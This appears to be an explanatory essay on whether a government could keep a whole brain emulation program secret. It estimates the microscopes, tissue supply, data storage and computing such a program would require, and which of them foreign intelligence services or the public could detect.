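# Could a state keep a whole brain emulation program secret?

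## What would a state be hiding, and from whom?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain's structure in fine detail, work out how its cells respond to one another, and build a computer model that reproduces the brain's behavior by reproducing how it works. Nobody has managed this for any animal, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) laid out the steps and argued that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

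That prospect is one reason a government might want to develop emulation first, and to do it secretly. Whether it could keep the program secret depends on what the work physically involves, which depends on what counts as an emulation.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes its definition from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

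Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can write new entries that match the diarist's voice and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would recall the actual memory or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. They describe a brain as a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and the brain's output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with state X and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of O. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the program is paired with one state of the brain. They concede that no program could meet this standard exactly, because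 brains are very plausibly chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until the outputs diverged. They suggest a looser standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

It is still unclear how much biology f has to include. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the chemicals that shift whole circuits from one mode to another may all matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question to be answered by experiment. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they measure faithfulness separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation without being very faithful.

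A state would have more to hide if it emulated a person's brain than if it only simulated the person. A passable imitation of a foreign leader needs speeches, letters and a language model, all of which fit in an office. An emulation requires human brains and the machinery to take them apart. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that one can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, given a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which they change. The measurements needed to build that database would be harder to hide than a theory, which a few people can keep in their heads.

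### From living brain to running program

Measurement starts with living animals, because modelers cannot tell from wiring alone how fast or how strongly a neuron responds. They use some of the recordings to set the values in their equations and the rest to test the finished model. Functional MRI, which is common in hospitals, tracks blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons, but only up to a few thousand at a time. Microscopes that film neurons carrying a fluorescent protein can record about a million cells in the mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but too slowly to catch every spike. No team has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In people, doctors record single cells only in clinical settings and from tiny patches.

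The next step uses dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections often just tens of nanometers thick. They image each section, usually with electron microscopes, which are sharp enough to show individual synapses but produce only grayscale pictures and show little of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, swells the tissue in a gel, now up to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses and fluorescent dyes can mark particular proteins.

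Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It makes two kinds of error, breaking one neuron into fragments or fusing two neighbors together, and people have to find and fix them in a process called proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts proofreading at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, although he also says that PATHFINDER, a recent tracing tool from Google, cuts the human labor about eightyfold. The result is a connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses joining them.

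To simulate a brain from its connectome, modelers have to add a functional model, the rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse responds and changes. The simplest rules treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, and the most elaborate follow individual ion channels. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters. Schons thinks good models of even a worm do not exist because modelers lack the data to set these parameters, more than because they lack computing power. The shortage is worse for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at single-neuron resolution to stay extremely challenging for the foreseeable future, so modelers would have to infer how cells behave from their shape and chemistry, an approach that Schons himself calls speculative.

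Finally, a computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated body so that its actions change its next sensory input. When its behavior differs from the living animal's, the team collects better data. A secret program would therefore probably have to keep its tissue work going for as long as the models kept failing, rather than image one brain and do the rest on computers.

### How far the field has got

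On September 3, 2026, Google Research announced that *Cell* had published the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, a project led by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus. Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed the map among the finished reconstructions in 2025. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons and as the result of a decade-long partnership. Januszewski and Jain write that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

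Nobody has published a whole mouse connectome. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected those synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Collman, a member of the mapping team, said in a 2025 CNN story carried by the station KVIA that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible, but that he hoped it would be in three or four years. He said the human brain was 1,500 times larger than the mouse brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain were still writing about mapping "a portion of the mouse brain", and they called the human brain out of reach. The best human sample at synaptic resolution is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues counted 104 fully proofread neurons in it in their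 survey.

Running models are less advanced than they look. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly finding food and grooming itself, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a model with simplified neurons, a small set of output neurons standing in for over a thousand, links between brain and body that the team chose partly by hand, and little learning. A critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that the body software could already walk and groom, so a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video.

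*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But its wiring comes from MRI scans, which cannot resolve individual synapses, and the program saves memory by regenerating connections when needed instead of storing a measured list of them. Stanford's Digital Brain Project, launched in November 2026, has even less to do with wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people.

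By the definition above, these are all simulations. An intelligence analyst who judged progress by neuron counts would conclude that the Shenzhen group was nearly done. Proofread wiring is a more accurate measure, and by that measure no one in the world has got past the fruit fly.

### Three secrets and three audiences

"Keeping the program secret" can mean hiding that it exists, what it is for, or how far it has progressed. The state might hide it from several groups, each with different ways of finding out. Rival intelligence services have satellites, intercepts and agents. The public has journalists and whatever the government publishes. The state's own legislators and scientists have a closer view, because legislators approve the funding and scientists notice when colleagues stop coming to conferences.

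Real projects already reveal some of these facts and withhold others. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American intelligence body, helped pay for the map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* names it as a funder, alongside NIH's own brain program, and reports that the work involved more than 150 scientists and led to ten papers. So both a spy agency's interest in brain wiring and the results are public. Stanford's private, philanthropic project was announced with much publicity, but it declined to disclose how much money it would receive.

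A state can keep some facts about a program secret even when others become known. Suppose a health ministry opens an institute to map donated human brains and says the work is for dementia research. A dozen officials know that the real aim is a working emulation. A foreign intelligence service recruits one of them, an administrator who can reveal this aim but has no scientific training.

| Audience | That it exists | What it is for | How far it has got |
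|---|---|---|---|
| Rival intelligence service | Knows | Knows, from its agent | Has only an administrator's impression |
| The public | Knows | Believes the dementia story | Knows what the institute publishes |
| The state's own legislature and scientists | Know, and vote or spend the money | Believe the dementia story | Staff know their own task; legislators read summaries |

Dementia research is the program's cover in this case, meaning an innocent purpose that explains its visible traces. The ministry hasn't hidden the building, and it has kept the building's purpose secret from everyone at home. But a rival government, probably the audience it feared most, has learned that purpose. Exposure means that a rival government or the public learns of the program and its purpose, so the program has already been exposed abroad. It could be years before anyone at home finds out, because the foreign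 service might lose its agent if it made an accusation.

Progress differs from the other two secrets because it is hard to judge. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and experts who had the technical write-up of Eon's fly could still argue about what to call it. A spy who copied every file in the institute might be unsure how close it was to success, and its director might be too.

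### Bostrom's argument

In a few lines of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gave the best-known reason for thinking that such a program would be hard to hide. Carrigan quotes the passage in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, mainly because he finds it politically naive.

Bostrom asks whether governments would see an intelligence explosion coming, meaning a very rapid rise in machine intelligence beyond the human level. He writes that intelligence agencies "do not appear to be looking very hard", but he expects them to start if prestigious scientists come to believe that superintelligence is close. He thinks tracking the leading project is easier than preventing all work everywhere, since the leader is likely to be among the best-resourced. Projects that need a lot of physical capital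 are also easier to monitor, "as would be the case with a whole brain emulation project", whereas AI research "requires only a personal computer".

The remark about AI is out of date, now that companies train their leading models in enormous data centers. This undermines the comparison but not the claim about emulation. A more serious problem is that Bostrom is thinking of authorities monitoring projects that they might later regulate or nationalize. When the state itself runs the project, its own security services guard it, and the monitoring is left to foreigners, who cannot send an inspector or demand the accounts. Relatedly, Carrigan thinks Bostrom wrongly assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security apparatus.

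Applied to a state program, the argument works only if four things are all true. If any of them is false, we can't conclude from the program's capital that it would be discovered, though a defector could still expose it even if no outsider had seen its microscopes. The argument also covers only the program's existence and purpose, so a rival could accept it and still not know how far the work had got.

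A first human emulation would currently take a lot of capital. Schons guesses tens of billions of dollars and says he could easily be off by a factor of ten. But prices in this field drop quickly. He cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put proofreading alone for a mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion. He now expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions, assuming software does nearly all of the proofreading.

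A foreign intelligence service can observe a program's signature, meaning any trace that reaches the outside, such as purchases, buildings, power use or missing research papers. It can't see the spending itself, so how much of a signature a billion dollars leaves depends on what the money buys.

Then observers have to infer the purpose from what they see, and this looks like the weakest of the four. Scientists map brains to understand memory and perception, doctors hope to test treatments on brain models, and some AI researchers want the brain's designs. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes an open American program, BRAIN CONNECTS, that aims at a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution one of the human brain. A hall full of microscopes and brain tissue fits that program as well as a secret one. Human tissue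 imaged down to the synapse, mass recording of neurons and very large models, all under one management, would be stronger evidence of an emulation program, but an observer would need to connect them.

Detection also requires someone to be looking. In 2014 Bostrom doubted that anyone was looking for AI projects, and AI gets far more attention than whole brain emulation, which has perhaps 500 dedicated people. A program might stay hidden for a while simply because no foreign agency had assigned anyone to find it. One striking result or one worried scientist could abruptly change that, and an agency that started late could still search old satellite images, shipping records and author lists.

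## Would the microscopes and tissue laboratories give the program away?

The answer depends mostly on how many microscopes it takes to image a human brain, and the estimates differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. With electron microscopes, a government would need tens of thousands of machines running for ten years, far more than the industry could supply without its own people noticing. With swollen tissue and fast light microscopes, it might need one to two thousand, which would fit in a large warehouse, but nobody has yet made the light method work at the speed this estimate assumes.

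Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, put a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimeters and a human brain at about 1,200,000, or 2,400 times as large. Microscopists can't save time by taking coarser pictures, because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometers wide and software has to follow each one through thousands of consecutive images. Collins and colleagues assume that tracing needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) smaller than 18 nanometers on a side, or smaller than 13 by 13 by 46 nanometers where the slices are thicker than the pixels are wide. They call this a best case, since poor staining can spoil an image at any voxel size. At 18 nanometers, a human brain contains about 200 quintillion voxels.

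### Electron microscopes

A transmission electron microscope fires a beam through a slice of tissue onto a camera. A diamond knife cuts the slices, usually 30 to 100 nanometers thick, and newer systems collect them on a tape that runs through the microscope. A scanning electron microscope sweeps its beam across a surface and records the electrons that come back. It can image slices on tape, or the exposed face of a block while a knife or an ion beam shaves it away layer by layer. Both microscopes hold the tissue in a vacuum and image it one small tile at a time.

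Engineers have made electron microscopes faster mainly by cutting the wait between image tiles. A group at Princeton modified old JEOL transmission microscopes so that the beam covers nine tiles before the stage has to move. Zeiss's MultiSEM, which the company advertises as the world's fastest scanning electron microscope, instead uses parallel beams and detectors, 61 in an early version and 91 in the latest. Zanichelli and colleagues put its peak speed at 3.6 billion voxels a second, but only 100 to 200 million after allowing for sample changes and downtime.

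Collins and colleagues convert speeds like these into microscope-years, where one microscope-year is the imaging that one microscope does in a year of continuous running. By their figures, the 61-beam machine that imaged the human sample described earlier would need 1.05 million microscope-years to image a whole human brain. The Princeton microscopes would need the fewest, about 333,000.

The Princeton figure is a generous projection. The group expected four microscopes, running 65% of the time, to image a cubic millimeter in 37 days, or about 0.2 cubic millimeters a month each. Collins and colleagues use 0.3, roughly the rate if the microscopes never stopped. With downtime included, one microscope would take closer to 490,000 years to image a human brain.

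Zanichelli and colleagues assume faster machines. They project that twenty 91-beam microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels a second around the clock, would image a mouse brain in about four years. That is 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain and about 190,000 for a human one. At 100 million voxels a second, the bottom of their range, these totals double. Elsewhere in the survey they estimate that a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 such microscopes five years, which scales to half a million microscope-years or more for a human brain. These are all projections, since nobody has yet imaged even a whole mouse brain this way.

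The costs are just as large. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts an estimate from the Wellcome Trust's connectomics report and puts the cost of imaging alone for a mouse brain at $300 million over five years. Twenty microscopes at $7.5 million each, plus the same amount again for maintenance, would account for about that much. At the same price per cubic millimeter, imaging a human brain would cost $720 billion. Schons's guess of tens of billions for a first human emulation can be right only if imaging becomes far cheaper.

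### Swelling the tissue

For expansion microscopy, technicians form a gel throughout a piece of preserved brain, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water, so that the tissue swells with the gel. They can repeat the process with further gels, and the most thorough protocols enlarge tissue 24-fold or more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes four to five days. The swollen gel is nearly transparent, which suits a light-sheet microscope. The microscope spreads a laser beam into a thin sheet to light up one plane of the sample, then photographs the whole plane at once from the side.

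Swelling also makes more material to image. Volume grows with the cube of the swelling, so one cubic millimeter of tissue becomes 13,824 after 24-fold swelling but only 91 after 4.5-fold swelling. Collins and colleagues paired published light-sheet microscopes with published expansion methods to estimate what each combination might achieve. Two of the three pairings use 24-fold swelling and would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. That is no better than electron microscopes, although light-sheet microscopes are much cheaper. The third pairing uses 4.5-fold swelling and would need only 11,363 microscope-years.

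The third pairing relies on an unusual microscope with very small voxels and a lens that can see only a short way into the gel. Its designers therefore image the top layer, dissolve it with a sheet of ultraviolet light, and move on to the layer beneath. They imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb this way in ten days, after swelling it 2-fold. The images were good enough to follow axons but missed some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold swelling would fix this, giving voxels of 12.4 by 12.4 by 30 nanometers, which only just meets their own standard. If 6-fold swelling were needed, the microscope-years would more than double, to about 27,000.

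Another route gives a similar total. In a method called LICONN, researchers swelled mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours on an ordinary confocal microscope. Based on figures in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, the microscope recorded about 17 million voxels a second, and a human brain would take some 890,000 microscope-years at that rate. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope for large samples, records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times as many. If LICONN tissue could be imaged at that speed, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

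That condition would take a lot of engineering to meet. ExA-SPIM is fast because it images a wide field with large voxels, and Collins and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because even 24-fold swelling would give voxels about 42 nanometers wide and 104 deep. Zanichelli and colleagues also judge its present resolution far from sufficient. Payne is more optimistic, writing that expansion and light-sheet microscopes can match the resolution and throughput of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and he cites the ExA-SPIM paper. He works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit that is developing an expansion-based method, and his claim makes more sense as a statement about what that method could achieve. E11 Bio has cells make their own combinations of marker proteins, so that software can recognize a neuron by its color code and might tolerate blurrier images. Using this method in a person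 would require delivering genes to the living brain.

The 16,000 figure is also based on imaging each piece of tissue only once. Building an emulation requires knowing which receptors and channels are at each synapse, and technicians find these by staining the tissue, imaging it, and staining it again for other proteins. Four rounds would take four times as long. The LICONN team has trained software to predict the locations of some proteins from the structural image alone, which might save some rounds.

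### A ten-year scan

Suppose a government wanted to image one human brain in ten years. The electron microscope figures below use speeds and prices from Collins and colleagues, except those for the 91-beam machine. Its speed comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the price of the 61-beam machine is used as a stand-in for its own. The LICONN estimate combines speeds and prices from Zanichelli and colleagues.

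| Instrument | Tissue imaged per month | Price each | Microscope-years | Machines for ten years | Cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam scanning electron microscope | 0.095 mm³ | $4 million | 1,050,000 | 105,000 | $420 billion |
| Princeton-type transmission electron microscope (projected) | 0.3 mm³ | $500,000 | 333,000 | 33,000 | $17 billion |
| 91-beam scanning electron microscope (projected) | 0.5 mm³ | $4 million | 190,000 | 19,000 | $76 billion |
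| Light-sheet, 24-fold swelling (hypothetical) | 0.18 to 0.27 mm³ | $104,000 to $120,000 | 373,000 to 545,000 | 37,000 to 55,000 | $4 billion to $6.5 billion |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM speed (hypothetical) | 6 mm³ | $175,000 to $250,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | $280 million to $400 million |
| Light-sheet, 4.5-fold swelling (hypothetical) | 9 mm³ | $300,000 | 11,400 | 1,140 | $340 million |

A government today would have to choose between using 19,000 to 33,000 electron microscopes, which exist in some form, and using perhaps 1,600 light microscopes, which don't yet exist in the form it needs. Collins and colleagues think a human connectome by electron microscopy is unlikely for a very long time. They estimate that expansion microscopy, the light-microscope method, would take 25 to 50 years, and call even that highly uncertain. A secret program that hoped to finish sooner would have to design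 better microscopes than open researchers have.

Other methods could change these numbers. UIC Today's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* describes how researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory are trying to revive an older technique, photoemission electron microscopy, because current electron microscopes are too slow to map a whole mouse brain. If it works, a program would need fewer electron microscopes, though nobody can yet say how many fewer.

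X-ray imaging is faster still, but its resolution is lower. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration that uses about ten synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), already images a cubic millimeter a minute. At that pace one beamline would image a human brain in a little over two years, but at a resolution of 300 nanometers, which is too coarse to show synapses. Swelling the tissue tenfold in each dimension would improve the resolution to 30 nanometers but multiply the volume a thousandfold. Even at the faster speed SYNAPSE plans for its next phase, one beamline would then need about 190 years, so finishing in ten years would take 19 beamlines. Synchrotrons are large, conspicuous buildings, and the outside scientists who compete for time on them would probably notice if 19 beamlines closed to visitors.

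### Buying the machines

GII Research, a seller of market studies, estimates that the world spent about $3.3 billion on electron microscopes in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. If all the 2025 spending had gone to $500,000 machines, it would have bought about 7,000. A fleet of 33,000 would take nearly five years of production at that rate, leaving nothing for chipmakers, universities or other buyers. The 91-beam fleet, at $4 million a machine, would take more than twenty years of world spending. The Princeton microscopes were converted from an old JEOL model, and the supply of old ones would run out long before 33,000.

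Few companies could fill such an order. MarketsandMarkets' *Electron Microscopy Market* lists Thermo Fisher, JEOL and Hitachi as the leaders, with Zeiss and Tescan behind them. Any of them would have to build factories, hire engineers and sign up suppliers, and its other customers would wait years for delivery. A government with a domestic microscope maker could keep the contract out of customs records, but it couldn't hide the worldwide shortage.

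Even an electron microscopy program sized for a mouse brain would stand out to specialists. In a £15.2 million equipment request that Wellcome has published, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology describes its centerpiece as the United Kingdom's first multi-beam scanning electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues say that only a handful of facilities in the world own several high-throughput instruments. The abstract of a grant in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* program names Janelia, the Allen Institute and the Max Planck institutes as examples, and adds that none of them could image a whole brain at nanometer scale alone. Wellcome expects, in *Scaling up connectomics*, that only a handful of centers will ever image a whole mouse brain. A buyer of twenty of these machines would join a very short list. ZEISS already gives brain sections for connectomics as a typical use of the instrument, so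 the seller would have a fair idea what they were for.

The maker's service engineers would normally do much of the microscopes' maintenance on site, so the program's contact with the seller would continue after delivery. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that maintaining an advanced electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it. Over a ten-year scan, upkeep would cost two or three times the fleet's purchase price.

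The light microscopes would be much harder to trace. An order for 1,600 finished light-sheet microscopes would attract attention in the trade, since that is probably several years' worth of world sales. But research groups often build their own from lasers, cameras and motorized stages, which many other industries also buy. The lenses may be the exception. The ExA-SPIM group has been developing a custom lens to reach finer resolution, and its maker could infer a good deal from an order for 1,600 copies of a lens that only brain mappers want.

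The large microscope order would also come late. On Collins and colleagues' most favorable assumptions, one light-sheet microscope could image a mouse brain in 4.7 years, and ten could do it in under six months. A macaque's brain, about a twelfth the size of a human's, would take a hundred such microscopes about ten years. A program could therefore work out its chemistry, software and much of its modeling on mice with a few dozen instruments, about as many as a well-funded institute might own. Its purchases would look abnormal only when it scaled up to primates and people, perhaps many years after it began. If it used electron microscopes, its purchases would look abnormal even at the mouse stage.

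Modelers also need recordings from living brains, which they can make with two-photon microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists have between a few hundred and a few thousand of these worldwide, and that a typical one costs more than $500,000. A program that bought two hundred to record from mice and monkeys would own a noticeable share of the world's stock. This purchase might be easier to spot than that of the light-sheet microscopes, and it would come earlier.

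### Tissue, chemicals and staff

Cutting a human brain for an electron microscope scan is a factory process. Sliced at 40 nanometers, the brain yields about 30,000 square meters of tissue, the area of four soccer fields. In pieces three millimeters square, that makes 3.3 billion sections, which would stretch 10,000 kilometers laid end to end. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automated cutting machines with wide blades could do the cutting in 11.4 years. Nearly every section has to survive, because a lost or folded one interrupts the tracing of each axon that crosses it.

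Expansion needs far fewer cuts, though nobody has a reliable way to make them. Collins and colleagues expect technicians to divide the brain into blocks a millimeter to a centimeter across. They note that cutting before expansion requires a support that can later be removed, and cutting afterward means slicing a springy gel. If someone solved this and used one-millimeter blocks, there would be 1.2 million of them, or about 330 a day for ten years. Each would expand 16-fold in width, to 16 millimeters, and hold about four milliliters of gel. If each block took five days to process, the laboratory would have about 1,600 in hand at once, totaling less than seven liters. The entire brain, fully expanded, would take up about five cubic meters.

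The program would use too little of these chemicals to show up in chemical markets. Tissue expansion uses formaldehyde, acrylamide and sodium hydroxide, which industry consumes by the ton. The antibodies are more distinctive, since the LICONN team stained for synaptic proteins such as bassoon and gephyrin, and few customers want antibodies for those proteins in bulk. A supplier could notice a large repeat order, but an order from a drug company studying synapses would look much the same.

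Osmium looks like a more promising clue, but the program would need too little of it for a trade analyst to notice. Electron microscopists stain tissue with osmium tetroxide, a compound of one of the rarest metals on Earth. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal by Abbott and colleagues for a complete mouse connectome, lists uniform osmium staining of nearly a cubic centimeter of brain among the main technical hurdles, because it is difficult to get the stain to spread evenly. Steeping a 1.2-liter brain in twenty times its volume of a 2% solution would take about 480 grams of the compound, three quarters of it osmium. Repeat baths, spoiled batches and practice brains might bring the total to ten kilograms over ten years. Even if the whole world used only 100 kilograms of osmium a year, the program would add 1% to demand. A salesperson might still notice the orders, because most laboratories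 buy the compound by the gram.

The two methods also differ in how much space and staff they need. If each electron microscope took up 20 square meters, including its pumps and room to service it, 33,000 of them would need about 660,000 square meters of vibration-free floor, more than ninety soccer fields. With one technician for every ten machines and enough crews to work around the clock, they would need about 15,000 people. At 10 square meters each, the 1,600 light microscopes would take up 16,000 square meters and, with the same staffing ratio, need about 700 people. If each tissue block took two hours of handling, the laboratory would need about 140 more technicians. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but the electron microscopes would still require an operation on the scale of a car plant, and the light microscopes one on the scale of a hospital laboratory.

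The program would need few brains, but getting them could be awkward. To preserve an animal's brain, researchers pump fixative through it as they kill the animal, because the fine structure starts to decay soon after death. To preserve a person's brain, the program would need a team present when the donor died and ready to start within minutes, or it would have to accept damaged tissue. Neurosurgeons and hospice staff would have to know something about the program. Satellites would not detect this step, but it would be the program's most disturbing one, and people trained as doctors and nurses would have to carry it out.

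### Compared with uranium and reactors

Nuclear weapons programs produce materials that have few other explanations. An enrichment plant works with uranium hexafluoride and leaves particles whose mix of isotopes doesn't occur in nature, so an inspector with a cloth swab can show that someone has enriched uranium there and roughly how far. A reactor gives off a lot of heat, and reprocessing its fuel releases radioactive gases that instruments can detect from far away. A single bomb also takes several tons of natural uranium to make.

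An inspector who swabbed an emulation program's imaging hall would find acrylamide, fixative and perhaps traces of osmium, which many university departments also use. The raw material for a scan is a human brain, which weighs about 1.3 kilograms and comes from a hospital. No international agency counts microscopes, and no treaty requires manufacturers to report their buyers. An outsider would have to infer the program's purpose from the amount of equipment, and would need to know how much is normal.

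An order for 19,000 electron microscopes would be so abnormal that it would prompt questions throughout the industry, even if the buyer gave a false explanation and nobody guessed the truth. A light-microscope program would be much harder to detect. It would need perhaps forty times as many microscopes as a well-funded institute owns, but it could build them from parts that other industries also buy. The best outside evidence would be a single organization acquiring thousands of light-sheet parts, a large stock of two-photon microscopes, synaptic antibodies and a supply of freshly preserved human brains. Each request would go to a different supplier or hospital, so a foreign intelligence service would see the pattern only if it had already thought to compare their records.

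## Could the image data and the computing be hidden?

A state could probably hide what the computing was for, but not the building that housed it. Running one human emulation would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, which in 2026 would fill one or two ordinary data center buildings. Satellites would record the construction, but their photos wouldn't show what the chips were calculating. The microscope images would be harder to hide, because storing them in full would take about seven million to seventy million disk drives. Compression might cut that a hundredfold, but it hasn't been tested on a whole mammalian brain because nobody has imaged one in that detail.

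### From voxels to disk drives

Collins and colleagues base their estimate on voxels 18 nanometers on each side, about 171 trillion of which fit in a cubic millimeter. They allow one byte per voxel, enough for 256 shades of gray, which makes 171 terabytes per cubic millimeter of tissue. At that rate, a mouse brain takes 85.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and a human brain takes 205.7 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes).

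Real scans would probably be bigger. With 10-nanometer voxels, each cubic millimeter yields one petabyte. That gives 500 petabytes for a mouse, as Schons also quotes from the Wellcome Trust's report, and 1.2 zettabytes (1,200 exabytes) for a person. The Princeton electron microscopes record voxels with a tenth of the volume of Collins and colleagues' 18-nanometer ones, so they produce ten times the data. With light microscopy, 1,600 machines each recording 946 million voxels a second for ten years would produce about 480 exabytes. Four rounds of staining and imaging would bring that to nearly two zettabytes.

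The table uses the same 2023 disk price as Collins and colleagues, $11 a terabyte. The last column shows what would be left after the strongest compression they cite.

| Images | Mouse brain | Human brain | Disks for the human brain | Human brain, compressed 128-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 nm voxels | 86 PB | 206 EB | $2.3 billion | 1.6 EB |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM speed, one round | 200 PB | 480 EB | $5.3 billion | 3.7 EB |
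| 10 nm voxels | 500 PB | 1,200 EB | $13 billion | 9.4 EB |
| Princeton-type electron microscope | 860 PB | 2,060 EB | $23 billion | 16 EB |

A state that was already spending tens of billions could pay for the disks, but they might be hard to buy secretly. At 30 terabytes a drive, the smallest human archive would need about 6.9 million drives and the largest nearly 70 million. Three companies make almost all of the world's hard drives, and together they ship roughly one to two zettabytes of capacity a year. The smallest archive would take 10% to 20% of a year's output, and the largest at least a full year's. If the state spread its purchases over a ten-year scan, the smallest archive would take 1% or 2% of output each year, an amount a big cloud company might buy without attracting notice. The largest would still take 10% to 20%. Imaging also destroys or uses up much of the tissue, so a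 careful program would want a second copy of the data, which doubles all these figures.

The drives would also draw nearly 50 megawatts of electricity if all 6.9 million kept spinning, at about 7 watts each. The emulation itself might use about as much.

### Throwing the raw images away

Collins and colleagues cite a preprint by Li and co-workers in which a neural network compressed electron microscope images by up to 128-fold without making the later tracing significantly worse. The network, a variational autoencoder, learns to describe each patch of an image with a few numbers and then to rebuild the patch from them. At that ratio, 206 exabytes become 1.6, which fits on about 54,000 drives. These would cost around $18 million and draw less than half a megawatt, and the order would not seem unusual to a drive maker.

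A secret program would be rash to plan on this much compression. The 128-fold figure is the best case and comes from electron microscope images, while the program most likely to stay hidden would use expansion microscopy. The images would also have to be compressed as the microscopes run, or the program would need the drives anyway, and Collins and colleagues say only that this will "probably" happen. Li and co-workers checked whether software could still trace neurons, but modelers also need to know the sizes of synapses and the proteins in them, and a network that preserves outlines well might blur these. Nobody would find out until the models failed, and by then the raw images would be gone.

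Even a tenfold reduction would shrink the 480-exabyte scan to 48 exabytes, which would fill about 160,000 drives a year for ten years. That is a large order, but smaller than some that cloud companies place.

The images would leave few traces on outside networks. The 1,600 light microscopes would together produce about 1.5 terabytes of data a second. Collins and colleagues expect a mapping project to send such data straight to a computing cluster on the same site, because cloud storage tends to be slower and less reliable. A foreign service that tapped the country's internet cables would therefore probably find none of it.

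Tracing the neurons is a bigger obstacle than storing the images, and Collins and colleagues call image processing a worse bottleneck than imaging. Schons puts the speed of Google's tracing tool, PATHFINDER, at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. If those are hours of human checking, a human brain would need about nine million working years, more than any government could assemble, even openly. Software would have to do practically all the checking before a human scan was worth starting. Results from another tool, RoboEM, suggest that software might be able to. Its developers put its computing cost at a four-hundredth of what people would charge for equally accurate corrections, though both the software and the people still made mistakes. Collins and colleagues leave open how fast such software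 could process a whole brain, so it is hard to estimate how many chips a program would need for tracing, on top of those that run the emulation.

### How many chips an emulation needs

Schons estimates that a model of the human brain with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI systems. A model of a mouse brain would need about 20. He estimates that the human model would need one to three petabytes of memory and perform about ten billion billion operations a second, assuming much better hardware than researchers had in 2024.

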